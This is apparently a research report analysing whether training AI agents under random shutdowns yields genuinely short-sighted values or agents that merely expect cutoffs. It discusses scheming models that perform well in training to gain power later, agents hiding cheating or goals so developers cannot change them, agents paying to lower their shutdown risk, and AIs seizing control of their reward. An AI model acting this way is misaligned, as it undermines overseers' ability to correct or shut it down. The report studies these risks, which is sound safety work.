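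Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove a general version of this. They show that if two ways of discounting give the next step a different weight relative to the present, then for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under one way of discounting but different behaviour under the other. This holds in nearly all environments whose episodes have a maximum length, and unlimited data don't remove the ambiguity. A hazard-believing agent's discounting changes in this way when it learns that the cutoffs have stopped. A developer could therefore know how the agent discounts and everything it does while the cutoffs continue, and still be unable to predict what it will do once they stop.

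Rawat and Rust describe an experiment that shows the same difficulty in practice. Fu and colleagues used demonstrations to train simulated four-legged robots to walk, then disabled two of the legs. The robot failed completely with a method whose learned reward was tied to the original conditions, but it learned to crawl with a method designed to separate the reward from those conditions. Rawat and Rust also point out that some predictions are safe despite the ambiguity, but an observer has to establish which ones.

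Observing the agent in more than one environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward function, up to an added constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. This suggests observing the agent under two different shutdown hazards. But the proof assumes that the observer knows which probabilities the agent uses in each environment. An agent that hasn't noticed the change in hazard makes the same choices both times, just as a value-myopic agent that ignores cutoffs does.

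Skalse and Abate also assume that the agent's beliefs about its environment are accurate. This limits their positive results, because inferring an agent's patience from its choices requires knowing its beliefs, and a developer who uses termination-hazard training doesn't know them. The negative results hold without the assumption, since an observer who is also unsure of the agent's beliefs has even more possible explanations for its choices.

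### When the hazard changes

The two agents act alike only under certain conditions, so their choices can reveal which is which when one of these conditions fails. The cases below start with the two agents from the coin example: a hazard-believing one with δ = 1 and s = 0.9, and a value-myopic one with δ = 0.9 and s = 1. Both choose 1 coin now over 2 coins in ten steps, because they value the 2 later coins at 0.70 coins now.

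Suppose a light shows that the hazard has fallen to 0.01, and both agents understand what it means. The hazard-believing agent's chance of surviving ten steps is now about 90%, so it values the 2 coins at 1.81 and waits. The value-myopic agent still values them at 0.70 and takes the single coin.

This reveals a difference only if the agent's preferences don't also depend on the light. An agent could care about the future when the light is green and stop caring when it is red. Those preferences would be odd, but if the light had been present throughout training, they would earn the same reward as accurate beliefs.

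An agent that is unsure of the hazard can also revise its estimate without a signal, just by surviving. If it starts out considering every continuation probability equally likely, it initially weights rewards at steps 0, 1 and 2 by 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Another agent could have these weights as its time preference and be certain that it will survive.

Skalse and Abate use these weights in an example about a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefits at the step after give 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so both agents buy the membership. At the next step, the agent with the time preference gives exercising a weight of 1 and the benefits a weight of 1/2. Exercising is now worth −16 + 15 = −1, so that agent goes home instead.

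The agent that was unsure of the hazard has survived one step. Its chance of surviving the next one is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. It therefore values exercising at −16 + 20 = 4 and exercises. The two agents had the same discount curve at the start, but they act differently one step later because only the unsure agent has learned about the hazard from surviving.

If the agent goes home in this test, it can't be the one that updates its beliefs correctly. But exercising doesn't rule out the time preference, because an agent with that preference may stick to its original plan. Skalse and Abate call such an agent resolute. The test also doesn't work when the hazard is constant and the agent is certain of it, because the discounting is then exponential, the only kind that never makes an agent change its mind merely because time has passed.

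### When the agent can affect the hazard

The equivalence between cutoffs and discounting also requires that the agent can't influence when it is cut off. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study what happens when it can. Their model includes an observer who may end the episode, such as a passenger in a self-driving car who becomes uncomfortable. Some actions add to a running cost, C, that the agent can't see. The probability that the observer ends the episode at a given step is

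1 / (1 + e^(b − C))

where b sets the probability when the agent has done nothing wrong. With b = 2.2, that probability is about 0.1. If the agent's actions bring C to 1, it rises to about 0.23. If no action has a cost, the probability stays constant and the model reduces to ordinary discounting.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game in which the agent earned rewards for overtaking other cars. In one version, it could also drive over objects that a simulated passenger wanted it to avoid. Hitting them carried no direct penalty but made the passenger more likely to end the episode. A standard policy-gradient method that ignored the terminations earned an average reward of 5.3. A method that estimated the hidden cost from past terminations earned 8.7. This method gave the agent the running cost estimate and used the estimated chance of survival as a discount factor that changed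 from step to step. Without the changing discount factor, the average reward fell to 6.9.

In the coin example, a similar choice would let the agent pay 0.2 coins to reduce the hazard from 0.1 to 0.01 for the next ten steps. The hazard-believing agent values waiting at 1.81 − 0.2 = 1.61 coins, which is more than the single coin, so it pays and waits. The value-myopic agent already acts as if it will survive, so it sees no benefit in paying and takes the single coin.

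If this option were available during training, the updates would favour taking it, and the value-myopic agent's behaviour would no longer be the best. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe avoiding termination and maximizing reward as "aligned", because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. A developer who wants an agent that accepts being shut down therefore has a reason to keep the hazard outside the agent's control.

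### When the agent cares about what happens after its cutoff

In the proof that cutoffs and discounting are equivalent, everything after a cutoff counts for zero. That is true of the reward the agent collects in training, but may not be true of what the agent values. An agent that wants more coins to exist could still value coins that appear after it has been shut down.

Suppose the agent can give up 1 coin now to plant a seed that will produce 2 coins in ten steps, whether or not the agent is still running. A hazard-believing agent that only values coins it is there to collect has a 35% chance of getting them, so it values the seed at 0.70 and takes the single coin. If it cares just as much about coins that appear after its shutdown, it values the seed at 2 and plants it. The value-myopic agent values the seed at 0.70 whether or not it cares about coins that appear after its shutdown, because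 it discounts them for being ten steps away.

An agent doesn't need to care about later coins very much for this to change its choice. Let c be the weight that a hazard-believing agent gives to coins that appear after its cutoff, compared with coins it collects itself. It then values the seed at

2 × (0.35 + 0.65 × c)

With c = 0.25, this is 1.02, so the agent plants the seed. In general, the chance of a cutoff lowers a plan's value only to the extent that the plan depends on the agent still being there, or that the agent cares about being there itself.

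Similarly, the tenant who would love an orchard might plant apple trees despite her insecure lease if she also wanted the next tenant to have apples.

Some long-term plans can continue without the agent that started them. Such plans may serve a beyond-episode goal, such as Carlsmith's example of wanting as many gold coins as possible over all time. If so, random shutdowns would discourage the agent only from plans it has to finish itself.

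Training updates can discourage such an agent from planting seeds. If it plants during training, it collects only 0.70 coins on average for each coin it gives up, because coins that appear after a cutoff don't count towards its reward. But the updates can't discourage planting if the training environment contains nothing like a seed, and an agent that understands the training might avoid planting until training ends.

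### When the agent is averse to risk

An agent that expects to be shut down sees a future reward as a gamble, while a short-sighted agent values even a guaranteed future reward less than an early one. If the agent dislikes gambles, its choices may differ between the two cases.

Whether an agent's dislike of risk reveals which kind of agent it is depends on the kind of risk it dislikes. Suppose both agents value each payment at the square root of the number of coins. A payment of 2 coins then counts as 1.41, and both agents multiply this by the same effective discount. They still make the same choices, because the formula works for any value they put on each separate payment.

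Now suppose the agent instead values the square root of its total, after any discount for delay. It can take 1 coin now, which is worth 1, or 2 coins in five steps. The hazard-believing agent sees a 59% chance of 2 coins and a 41% chance of nothing, so it values waiting at 0.59 × 1.41 = 0.84 and takes the coin now. The value-myopic agent is sure of getting 2 coins if it waits, but discounts them to 1.18. The square root of that is 1.09, so it waits.

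The proof split the expected total reward into the expected value of each reward, which doesn't work when the value the agent places on a total isn't proportional to that total. Training on expected reward tends to remove the resulting difference in choices the agent often faces, since waiting five steps earns more on average, but the difference could still show up in unfamiliar choices.

### A patient agent that can't see far ahead

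A third explanation for short-sighted behaviour is that the agent predicts distant rewards poorly. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes an agent that is perfectly patient and doesn't expect to be cut off. Its forecasts of what rewards will be worth are right on average, but become noisier the further ahead it looks.

A sensible agent doesn't take a noisy forecast at face value. It combines the forecast with what it would expect without one, and relies less on the forecast if the noise is large. Suppose that its starting expectation is zero and that the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, k. The weight on the forecast is then

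1 / (1 + αk)

where α is the variance of the noise added at each step divided by the variance of the agent's starting expectation. This is the same hyperbola that came from uncertainty about the hazard.

With α = 0.15, the agent on average values 2 coins at 1.14 if they arrive in five steps, 1.05 in six, 0.98 in seven, and 0.80 in ten. Going by these averages, it would wait at most six steps, as the value-myopic and hazard-believing agents do.

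This agent would respond to different information. Telling it that there will be no more cutoffs changes nothing, because it never expected any. But if it learns exactly what it will receive in ten steps, it waits. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that better forecasters will appear more patient. An AI agent of this kind could therefore start to act on longer-term goals just because it got better at prediction, with no change in its preferences or the hazard.

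### What people do

Economists who study long-term cooperation have compared random cutoffs with discounting in the laboratory. They can't run an endless experiment, so they usually tell participants that each round has a fixed chance of being followed by another. In theory, participants should act the same way if the rounds were certain to continue but the payments shrank at the same rate.

Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 40 points. If both defected, each earned 20. If only one defected, the defector earned 48 and the other player earned 12. The discount factor was 0.75 throughout, but different groups of participants played under different rules:

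- With standard random termination, each round had a 75% chance of leading to another.
- With discounting followed by random termination, players were certain to play four rounds, with payments that shrank by a quarter each time. Further rounds then came with a 75% chance each, and payments stopped shrinking.
- With discounting followed by a coordination game, players had the same four rounds of shrinking payments. They then played one last game whose payoffs stood in for the rest of the interaction.
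- With block random termination, players made choices in blocks of four rounds. They learned only at the end of a block whether the game had already ended, and choices made after the end didn't count.

Each participant first played twelve matches with these payoffs. In theory, players can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.29, so 0.75 was high enough. They then played six matches in which mutual cooperation paid only 24 points. This raised the threshold to 0.86, so players could no longer sustain steady mutual cooperation.

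Cooperation fell sharply after the change in payoffs under all four sets of rules, as the theory predicts. Among the three methods with random termination, the standard one produced the most cooperation. Discounting followed by random termination produced the most stable cooperation within a match, but more players always defected, and fewer cooperated until the other player defected and then defected forever. With the coordination game, experienced players' last choice no longer depended on how the match had gone, and they played the earlier rounds much as people play a game with a known end.

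Fréchette and Yuksel conclude that people respond slightly differently to discounting than to the chance of a cutoff. Some of the difference may come from expecting a longer interaction, because players with discounting first could expect seven rounds on average, while those under standard random termination could expect four. In theory, risk aversion could also make people respond differently to the two, but Fréchette and Yuksel argue that people are usually not risk-averse enough for this to matter with these payoffs.

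A Bank of Canada study by Jiang, Puzzello and Zhang (2021), *How Long Is Forever in the Laboratory?*, found less difference. It compared three ways of representing an endless future in an experimental economy where people traded with money, and people behaved similarly under all three. The two studies used different tasks, so their results are compatible. The equivalence may hold for some decisions and fail for others, especially those where each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

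Neither study compares a value-myopic person with one who expects to be cut off. In the discounted rounds, the experimenters reduced the payments for later rounds, so even a perfectly patient participant had reason to prefer early points. The experiments therefore compare two reasons for valuing later rounds less, neither of which is a preference for having things sooner.

These participants also differ greatly from a trained network. They read the chance of another round in their instructions and arrived with preferences formed over a lifetime. A network in termination-hazard training may acquire both its preferences and its beliefs from the same random shutdowns. The human results show that real decision-makers can treat situations differently even when the formulas match, which gives a developer good reason to test the equivalence instead of relying on the algebra. But we can't use them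 to determine whether a network has learned a preference or a belief, or how its choices would change if it had learned the other one.

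## Which kind of agent is training more likely to produce?

Training may be more likely to produce one agent than another even if both earn the same reward. *The behavioral selection model*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several motives that would all lead an AI to behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which of these motives emerges depends on their other properties, such as how simple each one is and how much unnecessary reasoning it requires.

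### An agent that knows the hazard

A value-myopic agent that also allows for the cutoffs discounts future rewards twice. In the coin example, its effective discount factor is 0.81 instead of 0.9, so it sometimes refuses to wait when waiting would earn more reward on average.

An example with invented numbers shows how much reward an agent loses by discounting twice. Suppose the wait for the 2 coins varies from one to ten steps, with each length equally common, and the hazard is 0.1. The best policy waits up to six steps and collects about 1.24 coins per episode. The agent that discounts twice waits at most three steps and collects about 1.19 coins, roughly 4% less.

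The updates can close this gap by raising δ or s. But if the agent's belief about the hazard stays accurate, s can't rise, so the updates can only raise δ. The belief might stay accurate because the developer told the agent about the cutoffs, or because the agent also needs to predict when episodes end. Training therefore pushes an agent towards patience if the agent knows the hazard and uses that knowledge in its choices. Value-myopia can survive only if the agent underestimates the hazard, ignores it or never represents it.

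The push toward patience weakens as the agent's δ rises. With δ = 0.98, the agent waits at most five steps and loses about 0.5% of the reward. With δ = 0.99, it waits six steps and loses nothing, so training on these choices no longer pushes it to become more patient. But by then it is already much more patient than the developer wanted. An agent with δ = 0.99 values a guaranteed reward a hundred steps away at 37% of its full value, while one with δ = 0.9 values it at about 0.003%.

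The order in which the agent learns things doesn't change this. An agent might become value-myopic early in training and work out the hazard later. It would then start taking the single coin too often, and the updates would make it more patient.

A small network that plays one game may never represent the hazard, because the hazard is the same in every situation and the network can learn good choices without estimating it. A language model is more likely to know about the hazard, since it may have read about reinforcement learning or its instructions may mention that runs can stop at any time. So termination-hazard training may be least likely to produce short-sighted values in the models that understand their circumstances best, which are also the models that could carry out a long-term scheme.

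### Goals without a time limit

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers whether models will develop unintended beyond-episode goals. One reason to expect them is that goals don't come with time limits by default. If a developer trains a model to solve maths problems and gives it five minutes for each, the model may learn to want the problem solved, and it could still want this after the five minutes are up. Carlsmith compares such a model to people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or beyond their control. In this report's terms, those people have a δ of 1 and a low s.

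A goal with a time limit also takes longer to specify. *non myopia stories* uses the example of an AI that earns reward for the stamps it collects each day. "Maximize stamps indefinitely" is a simpler goal than one that stops at 11:59 pm. If training favours simple solutions, it may favour the goal without the deadline. But a longer time limit isn't always simpler than a shorter one, and Carlsmith doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

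The saving is probably tiny. Carlsmith estimates it in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* from how many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) a goal might require. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average, or 0.0001% of the model.

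Even this overstates the saving, because a capable model needs to understand both honesty and reward, whatever its goal is. A simpler goal saves only some of the parameters that specify which known concept to pursue. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters.

Random cutoffs make it harder to tell which agent is simpler. With a fixed deadline, the short-term goal contains a duration and the long-term goal does not. With a constant hazard, both agents need a number close to 0.9, which is part of the value-myopic agent's preferences and the hazard-believing agent's beliefs. The hazard-believing agent has a simpler goal, but it needs this additional belief to earn the same reward. It is simpler overall only if it would have learned the hazard anyway, for example because it predicts what will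 happen next. The same condition decides whether double discounting pushes the agent towards patience.

### What a long-term goal costs

Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect short-term goals. Training never directly rewards a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and it penalises the model for giving up reward to influence later events. For example, the maths model might calculate that spending its five minutes on a passionate letter to the world would make a solution within the next century more likely than working on the problem would. If it writes the letter, it gets no reward, and training makes it less likely to write such letters.

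A developer can use this deliberately. If a model may have learned to want gold coins over all time, the developer can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and train it not to accept. Carlsmith thinks this could work well on a model that doesn't yet understand that it's in training. A model that does understand might turn down the offer to keep training from changing its long-term goal.

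This penalty applies to goals about what happens after the cutoff, not to patience itself. Even with δ = 1, a hazard-believing agent that values only the coins it collects itself makes the reward-maximising choice every time, so the updates have nothing to correct.

Long-term goals may also require more reasoning. Carlsmith estimates how much for a schemer, a model that performs well in training as a way to gain power later. Such a model has to work out that good performance serves its goal, and to check whether the time has come to act. If the model can do up to 10,000 steps of computation in a row on each input, and working out that good performance serves its goal takes ten of them, that uses about 0.1% of the computation available for earning reward. Saving 0.0001% of the parameters with a simpler goal looks small by comparison, and Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of extra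 reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

But a hazard-believing agent doesn't have to scheme. It may simply want coins and take the nearest ones because it expects a cutoff. Like the value-myopic agent, it multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, so the two agents' calculations can take equally long. The hazard-believing agent does extra work only if it keeps checking whether the cutoffs have stopped.

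Training might also wear that ability away. Redwood Research argues that a schemer's reasoning about when to stop cooperating may atrophy if it goes unused in training. A hazard-believing agent could lose its ability to respond to a new hazard in the same way, since a fixed habit of taking near rewards works equally well while the hazard stays at 0.1. If it could no longer revise s, the agent could end up as a habit policy, with neither agent's original motive.

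Another argument for short-term goals compares two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks. The other wants the money he will get at the end, so that he can make paperclips. Carlsmith would expect the first to stack better, because his tastes and habits are all about bricks. By analogy, a network that cares directly about nearby rewards might learn to collect them more skilfully than one that pursues them for some other reason. Carlsmith calls this argument speculative and gives it little weight. It also applies only weakly to the coin agents, since the hazard-believing agent also wants the nearby coin for its own sake, even though it would rather have two.

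Training could also favour long-term goals because they can earn a model more reward. *non myopia stories* describes an AI that wants only blue stamps, although its developers reward it for stamps of every colour. If the AI cares only about today, it passes up the other colours and loses reward. If it cares about blue stamps indefinitely, it might collect every colour for now, so that its developers don't change its goal before it is free to pursue it.

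Carlsmith doubts that training could easily find this solution, because each update makes only a small change and has to improve reward immediately. Caring about stamps for a few minutes longer might not lead the AI to hide its goal. He compares the AI to a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the man's brain seems likely to make him devote his life to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a network with many parameters are unreliable.

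How much these differences matter depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, which is how far training lets a model fall short of the best possible performance. Accidents such as when the developer stops training could easily outweigh differences of 0.1% in computation or 0.0001% in parameters, but they are less likely to outweigh the 4% loss from double discounting. These percentages measure different things, so we can't simply add them up, but the coin calculation at least gives a loss of reward, which directly affects the updates.

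### Whose reward, and over what time?

A model trained on reward may come to pursue reward itself. An on-episode reward-seeker pursues reward only in the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker also pursues it in other episodes, perhaps because it treats every copy of the model as itself.

Researchers who compared the two in an online post gave tentative estimates, based on their own judgement, for models deployed in the near future. If such a model is a reward-seeker, they put 55% on the on-episode kind and 45% on the beyond-episode kind. The 45% is made up of 25% for models that hold back during training to protect their wider goal and 20% for models that don't. The researchers favour the on-episode kind partly because they doubt that near-future models will be good at protecting their goals, and partly because they expect some training episodes to affect one another.

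When episodes interact, training can penalise a goal that extends beyond one episode. For example, a developer might have a model do a task and then, in a separate episode, reward it for honestly reporting any cheating. A model that cares about both episodes may hide its cheating so it can keep earning reward by cheating, and then lose reward for being dishonest. The model never faces this choice if episodes are independent, and random cutoffs don't create it because they only change how long each episode lasts.

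The 55% isn't an estimate of how likely training is to produce a value-myopic agent, because an on-episode reward-seeker may care about the last step of its episode as much as the first. If it prefers earlier rewards because it thinks the episode might end at any moment, it is a hazard-believing agent that cares only about what happens within the episode. Redwood Research points out that the danger from such a model depends on how long it thinks the episode is. If it thinks its whole deployment is one episode, it may have time to seize control of its reward.

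Redwood Research also describes a model that wants the return on each action, the quantity that basic policy-gradient methods use to reinforce it. Discounting and random cutoffs have different effects on such a model, even though both reward the same behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no cutoffs, the return gives later rewards less weight, so a model that wants the return is value-myopic. With random cutoffs and no discount factor, the return is the sum of the rewards collected. A model that wants this sum has δ = 1 and has to allow for the hazard to do well. If training tends to produce this kind of model, ordinary discounting produces short-sighted values more directly than random shutdowns do.

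Language models also get ideas about themselves from pretraining, the earlier stage when they learn from large amounts of text. That text usually refers to an AI by its model name, as if all its copies were one individual. A model that sees itself this way may not see a cutoff as its own end, because other copies carry on. The cutoff then gives it less reason to discount later outcomes, as with the agent that planted a seed for coins it might never collect. However, the researchers who gave the estimates above think that a model's idea of itself is probably easy to change, and training on separate episodes might narrow it.

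Models also may not measure time as people do. Carlsmith suggests that a model might count simulated steps, keystrokes or words, and says it is unclear how these would translate into hours and days. The unit matters even for a value-myopic agent. With δ = 0.9 per step, its effective horizon is about ten steps, which is ten seconds if it acts every second but ten days if each step is a day's work. A developer who tests the agent in a fast simulation could easily underestimate how far ahead it will plan in a slower job.

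Carlsmith thinks longer training episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because they give a model more practice at predicting and weighing distant consequences. A lower hazard makes episodes longer, so a developer who lowers it to get more useful work from an agent may also make long-term goals more likely.

Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 25% that a model will be a schemer, meaning that it performs well in training substantially in order to gain power for AIs later. He assumes that developers train the model with standard methods on varied, long tasks, and that it is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat better than humans. His estimate doesn't apply to either of the two agents here, because that training has no random shutdowns and many agents with a δ near 1 would not be schemers.

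### Near rewards that depend on the distant future

Cutoffs discourage long-term plans only if the reward for those plans arrives late, and a developer may reward them immediately. In an example from *non myopia stories*, an AI adds features to a company's software, and a person scores each feature by how many users it will probably bring in. The AI receives the score immediately, but to get a high one it has to predict what users will do later. It might learn to pursue long-term growth as a goal.

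Carlsmith describes this as a deliberate form of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal other than the one its reward directly measures. The developer rewards judgements made during the episode and hopes the model will care about results after it ends. A random shutdown after each score would not prevent this, because the AI would already have received its reward.

Distant events might also influence an agent that cares only about its reward for the current episode. Redwood Research raises the speculative possibility that future AIs could seize power and then reward earlier models for having helped them. A model trained with immediate incentives might act on this possibility if it wants a high reward for the current episode, however late that reward arrives.

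Redwood Research replies that some models may be too short-sighted to care about rewards that arrive so late, and that developers could delete the records of a run so that nobody can later use them to reward the model. The first reply depends on which kind of agent training produces, which is still in doubt. A value-myopic agent with δ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to a promised reward a hundred steps away. A hazard-believing agent ignores the promise only if it thinks it must still be running to benefit. If it cares about a score that someone could change after its shutdown, a low s does not reduce the promise's value.

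Even an agent that leaves training with mostly short-term goals may not keep them. Redwood Research suspects that if a model also has some weak long-term goals, those goals will tend to prevail when the model reflects on what it wants, because wanting reward now gives it little reason to make sure it keeps wanting that. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls reflection one of the most important things missing from the original account of how training selects motives. Carlsmith is more cautious, noting that some people reach very long-term goals by reflecting on their values, while others still choose short-term ones.

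### Short-sighted algorithms that learned to invest

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether algorithms set up to consider only immediate reward would produce agents that act that way. Their agent played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its current reward by half a point and raised its next reward by one point. Always cooperating averaged 0 points per step, and always defecting averaged −0.5. The agent couldn't see its previous actions. With the discount factor set to 0, it should have learned to defect, because defecting always gave more reward at the current step.

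Agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate instead, even though each learner's own updates were still based only on immediate reward.

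Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. The copying step can compare learners after their earlier choices have had time to affect their rewards, so it can favour those that accepted less reward at first for more later. But agents cooperated even when copying happened after every step. For that case, they suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it gets the extra point from that step and looks better than its rivals.

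They tested the two explanations separately. To isolate the first, they replaced the copying step with a second layer of REINFORCE that adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over one or more steps. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only when this layer counted reward from more than one step.

To isolate the second, they used Q-learning with no outer layer. Q-learning can credit an action with points that the previous action earned. Of 30 agents, 10 learned to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when the researchers started the agent in a favourable position and gave it one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect.

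The researchers largely prevented cooperation by moving learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from each investment. With this change, no Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time. It worked less well for small populations with frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests shift faster and further, and moving the learners did not solve the problem.

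The outer layer can be a developer's own choices as well as a formal algorithm. *non myopia stories* points out that engineers also compare training runs and keep the settings that work best, although this selection may be too weak to have much effect. A developer might train several agents with random shutdowns and keep the one that does best on long, uninterrupted tasks. That choice would favour a patient agent, even if every update during training had favoured near-term rewards.

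Krueger and colleagues did not use random shutdowns, and in their game a hazard of 0.1 would not have discouraged cooperation. Cooperating gives up half a point now for an extra point later, so only a hazard above 0.5 would favour defecting. Their agents were also too simple to be value-myopic or hazard-believing. In the REINFORCE experiments, each policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, and the Q-learning agents kept only a running estimate of the immediate reward for each action. Some of these agents gave up reward now for more later without any preference about time or any belief about surviving to collect it.

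## What happens when the cutoffs are removed or the agent learns that they have changed?

Once the cutoffs end, an agent that took near rewards only because it expected to be shut down should start waiting for larger ones, while an agent that places little value on later rewards should not. But the first agent may take a long time to learn that the cutoffs have ended, or never learn it. A network that takes near rewards out of habit may also keep taking them, because it has no expectation of shutdown to revise.

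### Four ways the cutoffs can change

We can compare the value-myopic and hazard-believing agents from the coin example with a habit policy that takes the near coin only because training reinforced that action. After training at a hazard of 0.1, all three choose 1 coin now over 2 coins in ten steps.

The developer can stop the cutoffs without telling the agent, stop them and tell it, falsely tell it that they have stopped, or keep training it without them. The table gives the prediction for each agent when it faces the same choice again.

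| What the developer does | Value-myopic agent | Hazard-believing agent | Habit policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the cutoffs silently | Takes the coin | Takes the coin until surviving has lowered its estimate of the hazard far enough, then waits | Takes the coin |
| Says truthfully that they have stopped | Takes the coin | Waits at once, if it understands and believes the message | Takes the coin |
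| Says falsely that they have stopped | Takes the coin | Waits at once if it believes the message, and collects 0.70 coins on average | Takes the coin |
| Keeps training without cutoffs | Learns to wait as the updates raise δ | Waits once surviving or the updates have raised s | Learns a new habit of waiting |

Truthfully telling the agent that the cutoffs have changed works like the light that signalled a lower hazard, which changed only the hazard-believing agent's choice. The message doesn't affect the habit policy's action unless training linked such messages to a different action. This test can therefore identify a hazard-believing agent, but it can't distinguish a value-myopic agent from a habit policy.

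A false message has the same effect on the agent's first choice as a true one, because that choice depends on what the agent believes. The agent can't easily discover that the message is false. Every step it survives seems to confirm the message, and the cutoff that would refute it ends the run. To learn that the developer misled it, the agent would need a memory or record of earlier runs. An agent with such a record might ignore a later, truthful message and look value-myopic when it only distrusts the developer.

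If training continues without cutoffs, waiting earns 2 coins every time, so the updates make all three agents more likely to wait. This happens only if the agent sometimes waits already, since a policy-gradient method reinforces actions that the agent has tried. An agent that waits once in 1,000 episodes would change slowly at first. But having short-sighted values doesn't stop further training from changing them, so a developer who trained a value-myopic agent on long, uninterrupted tasks could easily undo the short-sightedness that the cutoffs had produced.

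### What an agent can learn from surviving

When the cutoffs stop without the agent being told, its only evidence is that it keeps surviving. How much this changes its belief about the hazard depends on its prior, which is what it believed before seeing the evidence.

A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such a belief. An agent with the belief Beta(a, b) estimates the hazard as if it had already seen a cutoffs and b survived steps. Its average estimate is a/(a + b), and each further step it survives adds 1 to b. The chance it gives itself of surviving the next k steps is

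b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

If a = 1, almost everything cancels and this becomes b/(b + k).

A perfectly patient agent with a weak prior, Beta(1, 9), has an average hazard estimate of 0.10. It values 2 coins in ten steps at 2 × 9/19, or 0.95, so it takes the single coin. If it knew the hazard was 0.10, it would value the 2 coins at only 0.70, but an agent that is unsure of the hazard gives some weight to lower ones, as in Sozou's calculation. After the agent survives two steps, the 2 coins are worth 1.05 to it, and it switches to waiting. After it survives 90 steps, its belief is Beta(1, 99), its average hazard estimate is 0.01, and it values the 2 coins at 2 × 99/109, or 1.82.

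An agent with a strong prior, Beta(100, 900), also starts with an average estimate of 0.10, but that estimate rests on the equivalent of 1,000 earlier steps instead of 10. It values the 2 coins at 0.70 at the start. After 90 survived steps, its estimate has fallen only to 0.092 and it values the coins at about 0.77, so it still takes the single coin. It needs about 490 survived steps before it switches to the 2 coins. Until then, it makes the same choice as a value-myopic agent, although its δ is 1.

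Therefore, neither a delay before the switch nor a failure to switch during a test of a few hundred steps is evidence of short-sighted values.

Training at a constant hazard favours the strong prior. When the hazard is always 0.1, surviving gives the agent no information about it. An agent with the weak prior would start waiting after two survived steps and collect 0.70 coins on average instead of 1, so training would correct it. If the developer instead draws a new hazard for each episode, as Fedus and colleagues did in their path-choosing test, survival is informative and an agent that learns from it earns more. The weak prior is exactly right if the hazards are drawn from Beta(1, 9). A hazard-believing agent trained under varied hazards should therefore react much faster to a silent change than one trained under a fixed hazard.

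An agent can also learn from survival that the cutoffs may have been switched off. Suppose it is certain that the hazard is 0.1 while they are running, but allows a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone has switched them off. Each survived step then multiplies the odds that they are off by 1/0.9. After 55 steps the agent puts that chance at about 25%, high enough that the 2 coins are worth more to it than 1. After 90 steps the chance is about 93%. This agent knows the hazard more precisely than the one with the prior Beta(100, 900), yet it reacts almost nine times sooner because it allowed for a change.

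These calculations describe an agent that revises its beliefs. Once training is over and a network's weights are frozen, the network can revise a belief only by using information from its current run. A recurrent network carries this information from step to step in an internal memory. For a language model, the information is the text in its context, which it can read when it picks its next action. The network must also have learned to draw the inference, and training with a constant hazard never rewarded it for doing so. Without memory between runs, the agent begins each run with its original prior. An agent that needs to survive 490 steps before it switches will therefore never switch in a test made of 50-step runs, however many runs there are.

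A language model may have learned to reason about survival from its pretraining text, but it still has to notice that it has survived unusually long. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which real time passed between messages. The models often failed to account for that time when deciding whether to call a tool again or rely on an earlier result. Counting steps should be easier than judging elapsed time because the transcript contains the steps, so a risk of shutdown per minute would be harder to detect than a risk per step.

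### Networks that learned not to explore

The best evidence that a habit policy is a realistic outcome comes from experiments that varied the lifetimes of small networks. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn within each new one. The network's weights stay fixed during a task, so it can adapt only through its recurrent memory. Lange and Sprekeler studied when such a network would learn to adapt and when it would settle on a fixed behaviour.

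They began with a choice between two slot-machine arms. One arm always paid 0. The other had an average payoff that changed from one episode to the next, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1, and each pull added random noise. An episode lasted T pulls, which was the agent's lifetime. The unknown arm was usually worse, but an agent that tried it and found a positive average could use it for the rest of the episode. Lange and Sprekeler worked out the best number of trial pulls, n, by maximising

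−n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

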